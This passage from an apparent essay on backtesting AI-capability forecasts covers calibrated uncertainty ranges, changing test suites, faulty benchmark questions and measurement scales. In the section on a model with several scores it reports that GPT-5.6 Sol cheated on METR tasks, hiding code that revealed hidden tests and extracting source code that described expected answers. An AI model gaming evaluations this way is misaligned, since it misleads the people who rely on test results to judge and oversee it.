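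Showing that ranges are calibrated requires many forecast origins, including periods of both fast and slow progress. Pimpale and colleagues' backtest had enough forecasts to roughly count how many ranges held, but their results tables give only the average size of the errors. Epoch AI also judged its growth curves mainly by average error. Zhang and colleagues checked coverage for an upper limit on scores, not for a range around a forecast of the next record. None of these main results gives the share of prediction intervals that held over many origins. Until someone publishes that share, a stated 95% coverage rate is an assumption of the method.

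### Building ranges from past errors

A backtest can also supply the uncertainty range. The forecaster runs the method from many past dates and records how far off it was at one lead time, say a year. The spread of those errors becomes the range around the next one-year forecast. This range doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve, and it includes every source of error that affected the past forecasts, such as noisy measurements and a poorly chosen curve.

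A forecaster can use past errors to set a range with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the next outcome. If the next error comes from the same process as the n past errors, it is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 are ranked by size, so the chance that it is not the largest is n/(n + 1). A range that extends by the size of the largest past error on either side of the forecast will therefore contain the outcome with at least that probability. Nine past errors are enough for a 90% range and 19 for a 95% range.

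At long lead times, AI records are too short to set uncertainty ranges from past forecast errors. Year-ahead forecasts made a month apart overlap by eleven months, so their errors aren't independent. Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023, which leaves about three separate one-year periods. Setting the width of a range by the largest of three errors supports only a 75% range. METR's series goes back to 2019, but its first years contain very few models.

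A rough way to estimate an uncertainty range is to use the errors from forecasts with shorter lead times. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, predicting Elo from the date and then the score from Elo had an RMSE of 9.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a 90% range extends about 16 points either side of the forecast. For January 2026, that would have given 71% to 100% on SWE-Bench Verified, which contains the actual score of 80.9%, and 50% to 81.6% on Cybench, which just misses the actual score of 82%.

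But those errors came from test windows as short as two months, and the forecasts looked eleven months ahead. Suppose the average lead time in the backtest was three months. If errors accumulate like a random walk, they grow with the square root of lead time, and the range should be 30 points either side. If they come mostly from a wrong slope, they grow in proportion to lead time, and the range should be 57 points either side, which is too wide to be useful. Short test windows can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

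Percentage points are the wrong unit for forecast errors near the ends of the scale. Adding 16 points to a forecast of 87% gives an impossible 103%. Measuring the errors in log-odds avoids this and narrows the range as scores approach the ceiling. The past errors must also come from forecasts made using only the data available at the time, or the range will be too narrow.

The rank argument fails when the trend changes, because the next error no longer comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. A forecaster who extended the old pace from then on would have been about 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. If one-year errors before the change had never exceeded, say, 4 points, a range built from them would have failed within months.

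The misses would also have come in a cluster. A forecaster who refits the line to all the data each month still averages slow years with fast ones, so the forecasts remain too low until the new records outweigh the old. The ranges from this method can contain 90% of outcomes over a decade and still miss for a year and a half in a row, just when a planner most needs them to hold. Dropping the older data speeds up the recovery but leaves fewer past errors for estimating the range.

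An uncertainty range based on past forecast errors can account for changes of pace only if the test period contains some. Epoch AI's best fit to four years of data has one, in 2024. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, seeing one in four years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from more than one a year to fewer than one a century. A forecaster who guesses a rate of one every four years should put the chance of a change within the next year at roughly one in five. Because that is more than the 10% a 90% range may leave out, the range would have to include many of the outcomes that follow a speed-up or slowdown. How far it should extend depends on the size of the next change, and the 2024 change is the only example.

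## When the test changes between forecast and outcome

A forecast can also miss because the people who run a test changed it after the forecaster made the prediction. The error then has two parts:

forecast − new score = (forecast − old score) + (old score − new score)

When a test changes between forecast and outcome, the gap between the forecast and the model's score on the new version combines the forecaster's error with the change in measurement. The forecaster's error is the difference between the forecast and the model's score on the old version. The change in measurement is the difference between the same model's scores on the two versions. Separating them requires running the model on both versions.

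When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published the old and new time horizons for several models side by side (METR, 2026). The table uses these to split the errors of the 212-day trend extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR did not publish this calculation.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, minutes | 101 | 144 |
| Horizon on the old suite | 138 | 289 |
| Horizon on the new suite | 214 | 320 |
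| Forecaster's error, in doublings | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| Change of suite, in doublings | −0.63 | −0.15 |
| Total error | −1.08 | −1.15 |

The new suite accounted for more than half of the error for GPT-5 and about an eighth for Opus 4.5. These shares are rough because each horizon estimate is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 on the old suite, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Even rerunning the old tasks in new testing software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes between suites to differences in the task mix and random variation between runs.

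### Converting old horizons into new ones

METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the changed test, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer models rose, so no single factor can convert old horizons into new ones.

Fabricio Costa estimated a conversion in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint from August 2026. He took seven models with horizons on both suites and fitted a line to the logarithms:

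log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor, and a forecaster could correct an old forecast with one multiplication. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, one doubling on the old scale is 1.206 doublings on the new one, or a factor of 2.3, so the doubling time is divided by 1.206.

METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, and METR measured 131 on the new suite. For the period since 2024, the doubling time on the old suite was 109 days, which converts to 90, and METR measured 89 on the new one. The match is not independent evidence, because the line and the trends use many of the same horizons. But it means progress looked about 20% faster mainly because the test suite had changed.

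The effect on a forecast grows with lead time. On the old scale, a trend that doubles every 212 days takes 4.3 years to go from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to a one-month horizon of 167 hours. After conversion it takes 3.6 years, although the models are the same. Over the eleven months to Claude Opus 4.6, the conversion adds about a third of a doubling, which would cut that forecast's miss from 2.0 doublings to about 1.6. Across Costa's interval for β, the adjustment ranges from almost nothing to 0.6 doublings.

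Seven models give only a rough estimate of the slope. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 models. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, and errors in them would tend to make the fitted slope too shallow. A line fitted to the seven pairs that METR published has a slope of about 1.26, so he may have used slightly different data.

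He tried the same exercise on six models with scores on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the score. A forecaster could therefore treat the harder test as a simple shift in log-odds but not in percentages. However, MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, so it is a separate test rather than a revision of MMLU.

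METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 old models, partly because developers had withdrawn some and partly because the oldest needed different tools. Its long-run trend therefore combines horizons from the old test suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with horizons from the new suite for later models. The combined doubling time of 196 days is close to the earlier estimate, but this agreement is little evidence about the older models, because their figures did not change.

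Five weeks after introducing the suite, METR corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. The correction flattened the trend, whereas the new suite had steepened it. According to METR, other defensible choices of curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The same change of method could make a forecast of 50% horizons look too high and a forecast of 80% horizons look too low.

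### Records that do not overlap

Linking compute to capability is even harder. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 models with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

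A researcher backtesting a forecast of time horizon from compute has seven data points, none from the latest generation. Estimating the missing compute values from the other models would be risky, because companies choose whether to publish them and the strongest models' figures are missing most often.

Most of the capability figures also come from one source, METR's current suite, which supplied 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative records that Costa counted. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks suit a certain kind of model, nearly three-quarters of the records will share that bias. These percentages describe only the sample that Costa selected.

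Epoch AI's combined index also depends on METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI lists among the index's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures can't fully confirm each other. The list has grown from 41 benchmarks in an earlier description of the index, so a forecast in index points can be scored on a different set of tests from the one in use when it was made.

### One model with several scores

Even with a fixed set of tasks, the result can depend on how the tester treats unusual behaviour. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual agent program. METR counts exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

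A forecaster who extended Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes at 131 days per doubling would have predicted about 25 hours for the date of METR's report. The last column, which METR did not calculate, gives that forecast's error under each treatment of the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Forecast error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 – 40 hours | +1.1 |
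| Discard | 71 hours | 13 – 11,400 hours | −1.5 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | −3.4 or lower |

The same forecast was too high, too low or far too low, depending on which of the three horizons it was compared with. The highest and lowest horizons are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the assumed rate. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the middle horizon's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

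METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its standard method existed before the result, so a forecaster could have agreed in advance to use it. But that method gives a shorter horizon to a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, so it partly measures how often the model cheats. METR also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect that rate.

METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of other benchmark scores and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable in a safety assessment, but a backtest can't use this judgement as its outcome, because it is partly based on the trend being tested.

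The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of interactive environments that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the model two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard program that is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the first score to compare models. A forecast of 65% would have been about 2 points too high for the first score and about 35 points too low for the second.

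Elicitation, the effort put into tools, prompts and compute, can matter as much. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. That is more than the best accepted score rose in all of 2025, when new models and tools together added 0.95. A forecast that doesn't specify the level of elicitation could therefore be off by more than a year's progress even if it is right about the models.

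A forecaster can't correct for this by adding the same number of points to every score. Elaborate tools could have added at most 4 points for the three models that passed 96% with a small agent program, compared with 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Faulty questions

Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the three lower tiers of difficulty and 40% for the hardest tier, and has since issued a corrected version. When Epoch AI has only an old score for a model, it divides that score by 0.57 for the lower tiers and by 0.60 for the hardest, so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%.

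The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, almost exactly the 40% that the AI Digest survey had forecast. Dividing that score by 0.57 gives 71%, so a respondent who expected the best model to solve 40% of a sound set of problems would have been 31 points too low. The Epoch AI researcher who had thought even 75% was not unreasonable seemed far too optimistic, but would have been close.

The survey asked about the published score, so 40.7% is still the right outcome for scoring its forecasts. The rescaled figure is only an estimate, since it assumes that a model never gets credit for a faulty problem. A model could get credit by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer, or because the fault doesn't affect the answer. For models with scores on both versions, Epoch AI avoids this issue by using only the corrected one.

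OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Verified in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the 87% and 88% that the fitted curve and the survey had forecast for the end of 2025.

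Anthropic nevertheless reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, so models can pass at least some of the faulty tests. This may be because frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, according to the same audit. A model that remembers the original repair could match what a faulty test expects. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and the balance can change from one model to the next. A forecast of 90% could therefore come true partly because models had memorised more of the answers.

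### Old scores and new questions

Some tests continually add new questions in case the old ones leak. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly a model's score stops predicting its performance on newer questions. They used each model's score on questions from one month or year to predict its score on questions from a later one.

LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark with 1,055 problems dated May 2023 to April 2025. After merging variants of the same model, Thomas and colleagues found that the average error was 8.2 points for scores one month old and 18.7 points for scores twelve months old. Much of the 8.2 points is probably chance, because the benchmark has only about 44 problems a month. If a model solves half of them, its score would typically differ by 8 or 9 points between two equally difficult months. Chance can't explain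 the growth with age, which remained when Thomas and colleagues used the same number of problems each month.

Leaked questions could explain part of it, since models may have seen the older problems in training. To check, Thomas and colleagues kept only months after each model's training data ended. Using the previous month's score as the forecast still gave an error 49% lower than using the average of all earlier months. The error was 39% lower when the earlier months also had to come after the training data ended.

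The drift was smaller for 19 downloadable models on twelve dated collections, including biomedical questions, patents and legal citations. Repeating last year's score gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the average of all past years and 2.8 for a straight-line extrapolation. The direction of the drift also varied, as two GPT-5.6 models did better on newer questions about the news but worse on newer papers in a citation-matching test.

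The study follows the same models onto newer questions and doesn't test forecasts of newer models. Its success with repeating the last score therefore doesn't show that this method would work at the frontier, where models improve between releases. The study does give a rough size for the second bracket in the formula above. On LiveCodeBench, an unchanged model's scores can differ by about 19 points when measured a year apart. A forecast of next year's best score on such a test has to predict the new questions as well as the new model.

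### No scale has equal units

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that measures of AI capability can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. None of them has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that a benchmark's designer may have put most of the tasks at one level of difficulty, so ten points gained early may represent more or less progress than ten gained later.

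The combined index has the same problem, because the spacing between models depends on the choice of an S-shaped formula. METR's minutes are real units, but they measure human time rather than ability. With the corrected fit, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has 719. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to minutes, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. He thinks the logarithm of the horizon tracks ability more closely, though still imperfectly.

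The objection matters for the replays that started in 2024. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons rose faster from about then, and Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused part of the change. By his estimate, the benchmarks in the index released since 2024 separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. If the same gain in ability now raises scores more, steady progress could look like a speed-up. Epoch AI's formula allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction works only if all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

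A forecaster can reply that a prediction doesn't need equal units to be right or wrong. "The best agent will solve 90% of Cybench by December, in single attempts" is a claim about a score, and it is true or false whatever the last ten points are worth. The same holds for a range. If g is any function that always increases, then

a ≤ outcome ≤ b exactly when g(a) ≤ g(outcome) ≤ g(b)

Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the size of the errors but not their direction or the coverage. The old trend's forecast for Opus 4.6 was 536 minutes too low, or 2.0 doublings, and only the error in doublings is comparable with errors on weaker models.

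A backtest can also examine the choice of scale. A straight line fitted to minutes and one fitted to their logarithms give different forecasts, and later models' results show which was closer. Costa similarly thinks that an agent benchmark can be informative even when it changes, as long as the forecaster states the choices involved. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* expresses less concern about tests that directly estimate real-world quantities, because nobody has to invent their units.

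A forecast can be checked against a later result only if the scale stays fixed or someone records how it changed. Even then, an accurate forecast of Cybench scores doesn't establish how much damage a model could do to a real network.

### A record fit for backtesting

Costa lists six things that a dated forecast should report. The first is its target, including the benchmark version and how that version links to others. The second is the exact model, tools, grader and compute budget. The third is the data that connect the predictor to the outcome, the fourth is how the forecaster handled gaps, and the fifth is how far the sources depend on one another. The sixth is a test procedure, fixed in advance, that allows for changes in measurement and then scores the forecasts or checks how often outcomes fall within their ranges.

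A backtest also needs the data as it stood when the forecast was made, ideally with results for each attempt at each task instead of a single score. Researchers can then remove a faulty question, or count cheating differently, and recalculate every model's score in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closest to this. It keeps the old and new series side by side and links to the analysis code and raw data.

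However, METR's old-suite series stops in November 2025 and has no horizon for Opus 4.6 or any later model. Nobody can therefore split the forecast errors for these models into two parts as in the first table, and scoring the 2025 trend against them requires a conversion such as Costa's.

Costa recommends running a fixed panel of downloadable models on every new version of a test. Unlike closed models, these can't be withdrawn by their developers, so testers could still run them years later. The panel would have to cover the whole range of scores, because a few similar models would give a poor estimate of the slope of the conversion. Downloadable models alone may not reach the top of the range, which most forecasts concern, so testers would also need to run each new version on the current closed frontier models before their developers retire them. They would also need to keep the old version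 running long enough to test a few models on both.
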